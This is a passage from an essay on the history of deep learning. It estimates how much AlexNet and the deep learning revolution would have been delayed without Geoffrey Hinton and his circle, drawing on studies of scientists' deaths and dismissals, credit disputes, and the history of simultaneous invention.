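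A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Suppose each picture is a list of numbers **x**, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. The method looks for weights **w** and a constant *b* that minimise

½‖**w**‖² subject to *y*ᵢ(**w**·**x**ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every training example *i*

The gap is 2 ÷ ‖**w**‖ wide, so the smallest weights give the widest gap. Finding those weights is a problem with only one minimum, so every run ends with the same answer, whereas the result of training a neural network depends partly on its random starting weights.

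A straight boundary cannot compute exclusive-or, the function that had embarrassed the perceptron. But it can if the method adds the product of the two inputs as a third input, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Support vector machines get the benefit of such products without computing them one by one. For two pictures **x** and **z**,

(**x**·**z**)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ)(*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ)

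The right-hand side compares every product of two pixels in one picture with the corresponding product in the other. A 28-by-28-pixel picture has 307,720 different products of this kind, but computing the left-hand side takes only 785 multiplications.

On handwritten digits, support vector machines did about as well as convolutional networks, even though they were given no information about which pixels were next to each other. Support vector machines also had few settings to adjust, worked well with a few thousand examples and had a mathematical theory of how well they should do on new data. Neural networks had a bad reputation on all these points. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes two beliefs that kept researchers away from them. One was that networks with many layers were too unstable to train or would get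 stuck in local minima. The other was that large networks would inevitably memorise their training examples, which came from misapplying a statistical theory.

Most researchers therefore had sensible reasons to leave neural networks. The method they moved to compares training examples in pairs, so its main weakness appeared only with much larger datasets. ImageNet's 1.2 million contest pictures form about 720 billion pairs, but few people in 2000 had a collection large enough for this to matter. As late as autumn 2008, an AI course at Princeton gave Timothy B. Lee the impression that neural networks had become a backwater, while Li's team was assembling ImageNet in the same building.

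### Who stayed, and where

Some researchers stayed despite the harm to their careers. In remarks collected by Deep Dojo, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal recalled having to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks. They feared that reviewers would reject their papers because of the topic, which he said happened quite often. Hinton had faced discouragement for longer. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*, his professors at Edinburgh in the 1970s thought he was wasting his time, and he remembered a shouting match every week.

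Bengio and Hinton were far from alone:

| Researcher | Where | Main work, about 1995 to 2006 | Link to Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Toronto and London | Learning from unlabelled data | – |
| Yann LeCun | AT&T, NEC, New York University | Reading documents, recognising objects | Former postdoc |
| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal | Predicting the next word in a text | Had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs |
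| Patrice Simard | Microsoft | Reading handwriting and documents | Had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Lugano | Recurrent networks, including the LSTM | No close link |
| Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan | Switzerland, California | Speech recognition | No close link |
| Kunihiko Fukushima | Osaka and Tokyo | The neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks | No close link |
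| Shun-ichi Amari | RIKEN, near Tokyo | Mathematical theory of learning | No close link |
| Masakazu Matsugu | Canon, Japan | Finding faces with convolutional networks | No close link |

The table leaves out many smaller groups, so the field would have survived without Hinton. But several of these researchers were unlikely to produce something like AlexNet. Fukushima introduced the neocognitron around 1980, before LeCun's convolutional networks, but he did not train it with backpropagation. Canon wanted to find faces, and Microsoft wanted to read documents. Small networks were enough for those tasks, so they had little reason to spend a year on photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Far fewer people thought that large networks would eventually beat other methods at almost everything, and most of them knew Hinton. Schmidhuber's group was the main exception.

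### What the Canadian programme paid for

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, or CIFAR, funds groups of scientists who work at different universities. Hinton told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it offered him a fellowship. The fellowship gave him time for research alongside his teaching. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton also disliked taking money from the Pentagon, which funded most American AI research at the time.

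In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes its aims as understanding how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and building machines that learn in similar ways. CIFAR paid for fellowships, regular meetings and a summer school. The first school, in 2005, brought 28 selected participants to Toronto for a week. Hinton directed the programme until 2013.

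The programme's early members included LeCun, Ng and Max Welling, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, and Hinton's student Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who later helped develop dropout. They led or worked with several of the groups that might have replaced the Toronto team. LeCun's group in New York had convolutional networks, and Ng's group at Stanford was training large networks on graphics cards before he went to Google. The programme probably made each group more likely to succeed. It also made the groups less independent, because Hinton leaving the field would have affected all of them.

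CIFAR's *Our Story* credits the institute with "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence". This is CIFAR's account of its own success, and it doesn't consider what its members would have done otherwise. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had known one another for years and had other grants. Without the programme they would have met less often and recruited fewer students, but Krizhevsky and Sutskever could still have built AlexNet. Losing the programme alone would probably have delayed the deep learning revolution by months rather than years.

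Still, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, four years before AlexNet and before any of the large speech results. Few other funders would have paid well-known researchers to meet about a method that their own students were afraid to use.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining

University of Toronto Magazine dates the modern era of neural network research to two papers that Hinton published in 2006. He wrote one, *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*, with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, and the other, published in *Science*, with Salakhutdinov. Both offered a way around the shrinking gradients that made networks with many layers hard to train.

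The S-shaped curve causes much of this shrinking. Its slope is never more than 0.25, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by that slope at every layer. With weights of about 1, a gradient passing back through five layers shrinks to at most 0.25⁵, or about a thousandth, of its original size.

Hinton's method started by training the lowest layer alone, without labels. The pixels and one layer of hidden units form a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simpler version of the Boltzmann machine he had worked on in the 1980s. The picture determines how likely each hidden unit is to switch on. The hidden units then produce a reconstruction of the picture, and the reconstruction switches on hidden units in the same way. The rule for changing the weight between pixel *i* and hidden unit *j* is

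change in *w*ᵢⱼ = *r* × (⟨*v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ⟩ for pictures − ⟨*v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ⟩ for reconstructions)

where *v*ᵢ is the pixel's value, *h*ⱼ is the hidden unit's value, the angle brackets mean an average over many examples, and *r* sets the size of the step. If the pixel and the unit are both on for 60% of real pictures but only 45% of reconstructions, and *r* is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.015. The reconstructions gradually become more like the pictures.

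The next layer learns the same way, with the first layer's hidden values as its input, and so on up the network. Labels come in only after this, when ordinary training adjusts all the weights together. By then the lower layers already detect useful patterns, so it matters less that their gradients are small.

In 2006, Hinton's group got an error rate of 1.25% on handwritten digits, against 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.5% for a network trained only with backpropagation. None of these three methods used information about how pixels are arranged. Simard's group at Microsoft had already reached 0.4% in 2003, without pretraining, by using convolutional networks, which have that information built in. The 2006 result was therefore not a record, but it showed that a neural network could beat a support vector machine on a familiar test.

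Researchers later found that pretraining was mostly unnecessary when labels were plentiful. Cireşan's group set its digit record in 2010 with plain backpropagation, and on telephone speech pretraining reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point. The simpler units in AlexNet have a slope of 1 whenever they are on, so they do not shrink gradients the way the S-shaped curve does. Bengio's own group reported in 2011 that, on large labelled datasets, networks with such units did as well without pretraining as with it. Pretraining remained useful for tasks with few labels.

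Pretraining still had a large effect on who worked on neural networks. Bengio's and LeCun's groups published their own versions within about a year, Ng's group at Stanford adopted it, and Mohamed and Dahl used it for speech. Supporters could now tell a student or a reviewer that the old problem with deep networks had a solution. Their explanation of why the method worked was partly wrong, but it led people to experiment with networks of many layers, and those experiments succeeded.

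Hinton was not the first to try something like this. Schmidhuber had trained a stack of recurrent networks one level at a time in 1991, but as with backpropagation, the earlier version had attracted few followers. Without the 2006 papers, the next good reason to try deep networks would probably have been Cireşan's result in 2010. AlexNet would not have been four years late, however, because the development of ImageNet and CUDA also limited progress for part of that time.

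### Would newcomers have replaced them?

Leech and colleagues give what they call a "reductive answer" to why neural networks took fifty years to become dominant. Training them is expensive, and the cost of the relevant computation fell by a factor of trillions over that period. The internet also made data and labels much cheaper. If that is the main explanation, the people who stayed through the lean years were simply early. Once a graphics card cost $500, a newcomer could test a large network in a few days without being very confident it would work.

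A hypothetical example shows how much newcomers could matter. Suppose the hardware and data are ready, and each serious group has a 20% chance of a convincing result each year. With six groups, the probability that at least one succeeds in the first year is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. With one group, it is 20% in the first year and 49% within three years. But if low costs attract newcomers, so that there is one group in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, the probability of success within three years rises to 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%.

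Cheaper computers made it possible for outsiders to try neural networks, but most waited until somebody else had succeeded. There is little record of newcomers before 2012, although computers became much cheaper between 1995 and 2008. The lower prices also helped people who worked on other methods, and neural networks stayed unpopular. Leech and colleagues report that the number of papers on neural networks grew thirtyfold between 2010 and 2020, and they date the main influx of researchers and money to around 2016, after the 2012 breakthrough.

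The field needed only one capable group, not thousands of newcomers, and cheap graphics cards had already attracted a few. Behnke's group in Germany had a fast convolutional network by 2009, and Cireşan's group needed only a few days of computing on a gaming card to cast doubt on the belief that deep networks required special training. Neither group owed much to Hinton's advocacy. These cases make a delay of decades very hard to believe, even without most of the people who had defended neural networks.

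Hinton said in 2023 that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. He was explaining in an interview why he had left Google, and he also said that part of him now regretted his life's work (Metz, 2023, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*). He was consoling himself, so the remark is weak evidence that he was replaceable.

Hinton's remark also includes no date, so it would be true whether somebody else had succeeded in 2013 or in 2035. He knew the other researchers well, so his opinion about which of them were close would be valuable, but he did not give one here. Pioneers who want credit have the opposite bias, so the institute's claim about its own programme deserves the same caution.

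### When leading scientists die or lose their posts

Economists have measured what happens when a field suddenly loses a leading scientist. These studies have a great advantage over testimony because they compare people who suffered such a loss with similar people who did not.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It tracked their co-authors, 5,267 pairs in all, and matched each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author had lived. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. It fell more among those who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's. It did not fall more among those whose eminent co-author had good connections to the main funding agency, which suggests that the eminent scientists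 had contributed ideas rather than access to money.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 small subfields in which one of 452 star scientists had died with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had produced only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate was imprecise.

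Most of the additional papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars had rarely been in a position to keep outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels, and three edited journals. The researchers think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

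Fabian Waldinger used a much larger shock, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933 and 1934. The government dismissed 13 to 18% of university researchers, according to a Japanese review of one of these studies (小野塚 2012, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*). Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody, so Waldinger could compare them.

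In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied doctoral students in mathematics. He found that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much departments typically differ) in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points. Times Higher Education reported that students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals.

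Established scientists were much less dependent on their departments. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science*, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics from 1925 to 1938, finds no evidence that losing good colleagues in their department made scientists less productive. An earlier version of the paper reports that losing good co-authors did make professors less productive, wherever the co-authors worked.

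Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, also estimates that losing 10% of a department's scientific talent lowered its productivity by 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its facilities to Allied bombing lowered it by only 0.05.

### What carries over to neural networks

These studies count papers and careers, but we can roughly convert their results into a delay if we assume that a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work. Suppose this work took the researchers around Hinton six years, from 2006 to 2012. If losing him had reduced their output by 5 to 8%, the same work would have taken four to six months longer. A reduction of 20.7% would have added 19 months.

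That estimate is probably too low if a pioneer had left the field early. Azoulay and colleagues mainly measured the effect on established faculty members, who kept their jobs and their skills. If Hinton had left the field in 1990, Krizhevsky and Dahl would never have been his students. Waldinger's results suggest that students lose more than colleagues do, but also show that the loss is far from total. Talented students would have found other supervisors, though those supervisors would have been less likely to suggest neural networks.

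The increase in work by outsiders is the result least likely to carry over to neural networks. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. When a star in the life sciences dies, the topic they leave behind is respected and well funded, and others want to work on it. Outsiders stayed away from neural networks mostly because they thought the topic was hopeless, and Hinton was one of the few people trying to change their minds. His departure would have given them another reason to stay away.

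Hinton may also have slowed progress in one way, though by less than he sped it up. After 2006 many people in his circle treated pretraining as the way to train deep networks, and Cireşan's group, outside that circle, did best without it. Without such a prominent advocate for pretraining, others might have tried plain backpropagation on a large network sooner. This could have saved some time, but only if they had wanted to train deep networks at all.

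The German dismissals also harmed Germany more than science as a whole, because most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and many continued their research abroad. The comparison between people and buildings does not apply directly to deep learning, because mathematicians can work in a damaged building but nobody could have trained AlexNet without a fast computer.

### The Nobel Prize and the question of credit

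In October 2024 John Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that "enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hinton's Boltzmann machine built on a network that Hopfield had described in 1982. Schmidhuber objected that the prize overlooked earlier work. *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point* (Wadhwa, 2024) summarises the complaint, which concerns Werbos's 1974 thesis and a learning model Amari published in 1972.

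Schmidhuber had made a similar argument about a 2015 article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he wrote that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and the person who popularised it should get credit only for popularising it. This is a reasonable rule for assigning credit, but it does not show how much later the method would have been invented or adopted without either person.

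Amari's and Werbos's earlier work is good evidence that the field could have found Hopfield's and Hinton's ideas without them. But the history of backpropagation shows that people who get others to use an idea can be harder to replace than those who discover it, so the existence of earlier discoverers can even make a populariser look more important.

Shares of credit also have to add up to 100%, while counterfactual effects do not. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher who once studied in Lugano, gives an example in a blog post about credit for deep learning. One person has all the ideas but can explain them to only one other person. The second can explain them to only one more, who explains them to the whole world. Dettmers divides the credit using a formula for ranking web pages, which gives the three people 34%, 43% and 23%. But if any of the three had been missing, the world would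 have learned nothing, so each had the same counterfactual effect.

The Nobel Prize rewarded work that contributed little directly to AlexNet in 2012, which used neither a Boltzmann machine nor pretraining. The Boltzmann machine mattered mainly because it led to the 2006 method, which encouraged people to try deep networks. Hinton probably affected the date of AlexNet most by training students and persuading other people, neither of which is in the Nobel citation.

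### Removing Hinton, his group or the whole circle

The delay depends heavily on how many people disappear and when. These estimates are for the first convincing result on photographs, with ImageNet and graphics cards still available:

| Removal | What the field loses | Who is left | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Toronto group in 2012 | AlexNet | New York, Google, Stanford, Montreal, Lugano | 1 to 2 years |
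| Hinton alone, from 1990 | His later students, the 2006 method, probably the Canadian programme | LeCun, Bengio, Lugano, other speech researchers | 2 to 4 years |
| The whole circle, from 1990 | All of these, plus LeCun, Bengio and the people they trained | Lugano, Behnke's group, Japan, other speech researchers | 3 to 8 years |

Removing Hinton alone in January 2012 would have delayed deep learning much less than removing the whole Toronto group. Sutskever had proposed the ImageNet project and Krizhevsky had written the program, so they could probably have finished it without their supervisor, perhaps a few months later.

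If Hinton had left the field in 1990, LeCun would still have had convolutional networks, but fewer allies and fewer trained people to hire. The speech results that encouraged companies to invest would have come two to five years later. LeCun's group would still have had graphics cards and ImageNet, and DanNet would probably still have won its contests. Someone could plausibly have matched AlexNet between 2014 and 2016.

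The estimate for the whole circle is the least certain. LeCun published his digit reader in 1989, so the basic design would have survived, and Schmidhuber's group could have built something like DanNet. But that might have taken longer without the circle's public test collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and even with those collections available, the group never entered the ImageNet contest. If the group had decided to try large photographs, the delay could have been as short as three years, but otherwise the field would have had to wait for a newcomer to try them.

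The falling price of computing sets a rough limit on how long that wait could have been. At Epoch AI's rate, with computing power per dollar doubling every 2.07 years, the same money would have bought about 7.5 times as much in 2018 as in 2012. A student could then have trained AlexNet in about 18 hours instead of five to six days, and could have tried dozens of designs in a summer. Some of those students would have had no loyalty to neural networks, so a delay much longer than eight years seems unlikely.

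If the whole circle had been missing, the field's switch to deep learning would have taken even longer. In 2013 companies and universities could hire people from Toronto, New York, Montreal and Stanford who already knew how to train large networks. Without the circle there would have been far fewer such people, and after a surprising result from Lugano or from an unknown student, the field would first have had to train more experts.

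## What simultaneous invention in other fields suggests

Most of the delay estimates so far rest on judgements about particular rivals, such as LeCun's group in New York. Other fields offer a check on these judgements, because scholars have collected many cases of two or more people making the same discovery independently. In each case, the gap between the first discovery and the second roughly measures how much later the discovery would have come without the first person. But the collections leave out every discovery that only one person made, so they can easily make discoverers look more replaceable than they were.

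### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, a popular essay, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the invention of the steamboat and six to that of the electric railway. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

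Robert Merton built a general theory from such cases in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) and extended it in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He thought a discovery became almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools existed and a fair number of researchers were paying attention to the problem.

People who quote Merton often forget his second condition, that enough researchers focus on the problem. Historians rarely know how many people worked on a problem and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make success likely within a given time. Merton warned that if a funder cuts the number to one or two, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable". In the early 2000s, most of the tools for deep learning were on their way, but few researchers were paying attention to the field.

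Merton also argued that most singletons, discoveries with only one known discoverer, would have been multiples if someone had not published first. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's reasons was that scientists worry so much about priority that they must expect rivals. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, recalled dropping a set of questions when he saw others following the same line. But fear of rivals is weak evidence that the rivals exist, and a researcher who gives up usually leaves no publication to count.

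Merton's theory still allows for exceptional people. He thought that others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them. On this view, replacing Hinton would have required several people, each doing part of what he did.

### The telephone

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone in Washington. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice that Gray was working on one. Both men had started with the same commercial problem, sending several telegraph messages along one wire, and both tried to solve it by giving each message its own musical tone. A voice is a mixture of tones, so a wire that carries several tones at once might also carry speech.

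In Gray's design, the voice moved a rod in a conducting liquid, which changed the circuit's resistance and therefore the current. Bell's application mainly described a vibrating piece of iron that produced a varying current in a coil, although it also covered changes in resistance. Bell first transmitted clear speech in March, using a liquid transmitter much like Gray's, and people have accused him of copying it ever since. Accounts also disagree about whose papers arrived first on the day both men filed. These disputes affect who deserves credit, but they hardly affect the delay, because neither man had a telephone that could transmit clear speech when he filed.

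Without Bell, somebody would probably have had a working telephone within months, but a telephone business might have taken longer. *Progression of the Inevitable* reports that Gray's lawyer thought the device "was not worth serious attention" and persuaded him not to fight for priority. At least three other people had built working models years earlier without turning them into a business. One of them, Antonio Meucci, was too poor to keep up his claim after 1874. But Thomas Edison invented an improved microphone for the telephone the year after Bell's patent, so there was a capable and ambitious person close to taking Bell's place. A fair guess is that commercial use would have come one or two years later.

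### The light bulb

Edison had far more predecessors than Bell did. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history by Robert Friedel and Paul Israel that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs, all of whom passed a current through a thin conductor until it glowed. In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, nevertheless credits Edison's laboratory with the invention. He counts an impractical device only as a prototype, and the earlier bulbs burned out quickly or used expensive materials such as platinum.

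Joseph Swan in England was Edison's closest rival. He had tried carbon filaments decades earlier, but the vacuum pumps of the time left enough air in the bulb to burn the carbon. Much better pumps arrived in the 1860s and 1870s, and both men used them. Swan showed a carbon lamp in Newcastle in early 1879, several months before Edison's first successful one.

The important difference was the filament. Swan's early lamps used a thick carbon rod with low electrical resistance, while Edison wanted a thin filament with high resistance. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes, while one with 100 ohms draws only 1. The heat lost in the supply wires grows with the square of the current, so the second lamp wastes a hundredth as much. Edison could therefore light a district through affordable copper wires, and he opened a power station in New York in 1882.

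Without Edison, the world would still have had a carbon lamp at almost the same time. Swan soon changed to thin filaments too, but by then he knew of Edison's lamp. Electric lighting for a whole district might have come a few years later.

### Natural selection

Charles Darwin worked out natural selection in 1838, after reading Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply. He wrote a long essay about the theory in 1844 but did not publish it. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace, then in what is now Indonesia, remembered Malthus's book and reached the same theory. He sent his essay to Darwin. That July, Darwin's friends had extracts from both men's work read to a scientific society in London.

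Darwin and Wallace made their discoveries twenty years apart, but removing Darwin would hardly have delayed publication, because Wallace had already written his essay. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck died in 1829, so he could not have found the theory in their place, although *Progression of the Inevitable* suggests he might have if both men had died. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, is a better example. He published the basic idea in 1831 in the appendix to a book about timber for warships, and hardly anyone noticed.

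The encyclopedia article *Multiple discovery* says that neither the reading of Darwin and Wallace's joint paper nor its appearance in print attracted interest. Readers paid attention in 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, which drew on two decades of collected evidence. Wallace could have written such a book, but he was travelling and did not return to England until 1862. Darwin's book convinced many biologists that species evolve, but not that natural selection was the main cause. The historian Peter Bowler has argued that, without Darwin, other theories of evolution would have dominated and natural selection would have come rather late.

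| Case | What the rivals shared | What differed | Likely delay for a first version | Likely delay for wide use or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Work on multi-tone telegraphs | The transmitter, and Gray's lack of interest | Months | 1 to 2 years |
| Light bulb | Carbon filaments and better pumps | Edison's high-resistance filament | Under a year | A few years |
| Natural selection | Malthus, and years of collecting specimens | Darwin's evidence | Almost none | Several years, perhaps decades |

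The last column depends on guesses about what Gray, Swan and Wallace would have done next. In all three cases, though, losing the famous person would have delayed wide use or acceptance more than it would have delayed the first version. Backpropagation followed the same pattern, with several discoverers and few early users.

### Simonton's chance model

Counting multiples can't show whether a discovery was inevitable, because chance alone produces many multiples. Suppose 100 researchers, unaware of each other, each have a 1% chance of making a certain discovery in some period. On average one succeeds, but the actual number varies. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

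With many researchers and small individual chances, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* discoverers is

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

where *m* is the average number and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. Each row below assumes a different average:

| Average number of discoverers (*m*) | Nobody | One person | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
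|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, about a quarter of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, which is enough for a long list of simultaneous discoveries. But 58% of the discoveries actually made have only one discoverer, and without that person, nobody would have made them in the period.

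The psychologist Dean Simonton tested this model on historical lists. These lists leave out discoveries made by only one person or by nobody, so he could only compare how many had two, three or more discoverers. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to doubles is *m* ÷ 3, so an average of one gives three doubles for every triple. *Progression of the Inevitable* reports that Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with others to get 1,546 cases, and found that the numbers fitted a Poisson pattern.

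The model's good fit to the lists does not confirm its figure of 37% for discoveries that nobody makes, because different versions fit equally well but give different figures. The model also treats researchers as interchangeable and every discovery as equally likely. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the Poisson pattern using citations to more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as the same discovery if each independently replaced the same older work in later reference lists. They agreed with Merton that discoveries arise more from historical circumstances than from individual genius, but found a long tail that the simple model does not predict, as one would expect if researchers crowd onto some problems and neglect others. Their measure is indirect, because two papers can replace the same older work without making the same discovery.

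### Why the lists mislead

Lists of simultaneous discoveries show only that independent discovery is possible, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* To measure how common it is, researchers need a complete record of some field, including the discoveries nobody duplicated.

In structural biology, researchers who work out the shape of a protein deposit it in a shared database, usually before anyone else can see it, so the database records teams that were unknowingly working on the same protein. Clancy reports a study by Hill and Stein that found more than one team for only 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In a survey from 1966, 1.2% of scientists said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. In the Poisson model, a rate that low implies an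 average of about 0.05 discoverers, a twentieth of the average in Simonton's example, although the two averages cover different lengths of time.

Clancy converts such rates into a waiting time. If the chance that someone makes a discovery is *r* each year, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 2 to 3% a year, that chance is 54 to 67% after 20 years. Solving the formula for a 50% chance gives a median delay of about 27 years at 2.5% a year, 6.6 years at 10% and two years at 30%.

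Important discoveries attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy therefore uses a 10% chance of success each year as an example for important ideas, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody succeeds within 20 years. He thinks the most fragile ideas are "important in retrospect but not in prospect", because few people pursue them.

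People who compile lists also have to decide what counts as the same discovery. The two astronomers who predicted Neptune in 1846 calculated different orbits, which happened to put it in nearly the same place that year. A broad definition makes almost any invention a multiple. It would group James Watt's steam engine with the steam-driven spinning ball that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century. But Watt's engine was useful because it produced far more turning force, a quarter of a million times as much by one analysis that Crawford cites.

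Rivals may also have learned from each other. Even without copying, scientists who read the same journals tend to work on the same problems. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Papers from the two sides became steadily less similar in topic until the war ended. The Cold War separated scientists for longer. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said a problem had stumped him for 20 years and no one he asked in America could help. He found that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

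By contrast, physicists working in secret during the Second World War often reached the same result. They needed a formula to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself, and *Progression of the Inevitable* cites the historian Spencer Weart, who found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States derived it separately. The teams wrote it differently, and only two used it in their experiments. All six had strong reasons to work on the problem and shared the physics published before the war, so they met both of Merton's conditions, unlike many mathematicians working on less urgent questions.

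### Discoveries without a second discoverer

Gregor Mendel is often cited as a scientist with no rival. He published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists mostly ignored them until other researchers rediscovered them in 1900. His experiments needed only pea plants, patience and simple arithmetic, so somebody could probably have done them centuries earlier. Yet genetics would have developed only slightly later without him, because the field started to grow only after the rediscovery. It is easiest to show that a discovery had no rival when everyone neglected it, but neglected discoveries are often the ones whose loss would have changed least.

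When a discovery succeeds at once, potential rivals stop looking for it, so historians have to judge how close they were. Einstein's two theories of relativity show how much the answer can vary. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity before 1905. But the people who came closest to general relativity, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were building on Einstein's own work and would have lacked that starting point without him. Similarly, if Hinton had left the field in 1990, the groups closest to matching Toronto's work would have lacked some of the work they built on.

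Barbara McClintock's discovery that some genes change position suggests that acceptance can take decades even when the discoverer keeps working. She found the evidence in maize in the 1940s, but most geneticists accepted it only after molecular biologists found similar genes in other organisms in the 1960s and 1970s. Most geologists took about as long to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Both ideas went against what most experts believed, as deep learning did, but testing them was slow, whereas another laboratory could run AlexNet's code and check the result within weeks.

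Chaos theory has also been proposed as a singleton, but this is doubtful. Edward Lorenz found in 1961 that tiny differences in the starting values of a weather simulation soon led to completely different weather. Few people could run such simulations in 1961, but many more could by 1970. Lorenz found chaos soon after computers made it visible, which would be a strange coincidence if nobody else would have found it for decades. Whatever his talent, the early date suggests that others with computers would soon have seen the same thing.

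The same argument applies to AlexNet, which appeared about three years after ImageNet, the last of its main ingredients. But it is weaker for AlexNet than for chaos. Lorenz found chaos by accident, while the Toronto group had wanted large neural networks to succeed for years and was looking for the means. We can therefore infer less from the group's speed about how soon others would have succeeded.

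### How long inventions wait once they are possible

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, used the language model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). He found that most could not have, and that most useful inventions appeared fairly soon after they became possible.

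An invention that arrives "soon" after it becomes possible can still take many years. Powered flight needed an engine with a lot of power for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest realistic date for an aeroplane. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later, and Marginal Revolution counts this as only just behind the earliest date. Fifteen years is longer than any delay estimated so far for AlexNet.

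The study also found inventions that came very late, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. Anaesthesia is the most relevant to neural networks. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in print in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons did not start using anaesthetics until the 1840s, despite a great need for them.

Claude's estimates of the earliest possible dates could be wrong in either direction. A language model learns from existing histories, which tend to explain why an invention came when it did. It may therefore list too many ingredients as necessary, making the waits look too short. It may also miss an obscure part or material, making them look too long. Language models have named the gene-editing method CRISPR when asked for discoveries with no independent discoverer, though more than one group developed it. Potter published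 the full prompt and output for every invention, so historians can check individual cases. Until they do, his general finding is more reliable than any single date.

Jason Crawford proposes a stricter test for anyone who claims that an invention had to wait for a particular technology. His model is the electronic computer, which he thinks had to wait for the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. Armies and businesses badly wanted faster calculation. Engineers had already built machines without tubes, such as the Harvard Mark I. Speed was the measure that mattered, and ENIAC, the first fully electronic computer in Crawford's account, multiplied more than 2,000 times as fast as the Mark I. Tubes caused the difference. AlexNet's ingredients meet these requirements to different degrees:

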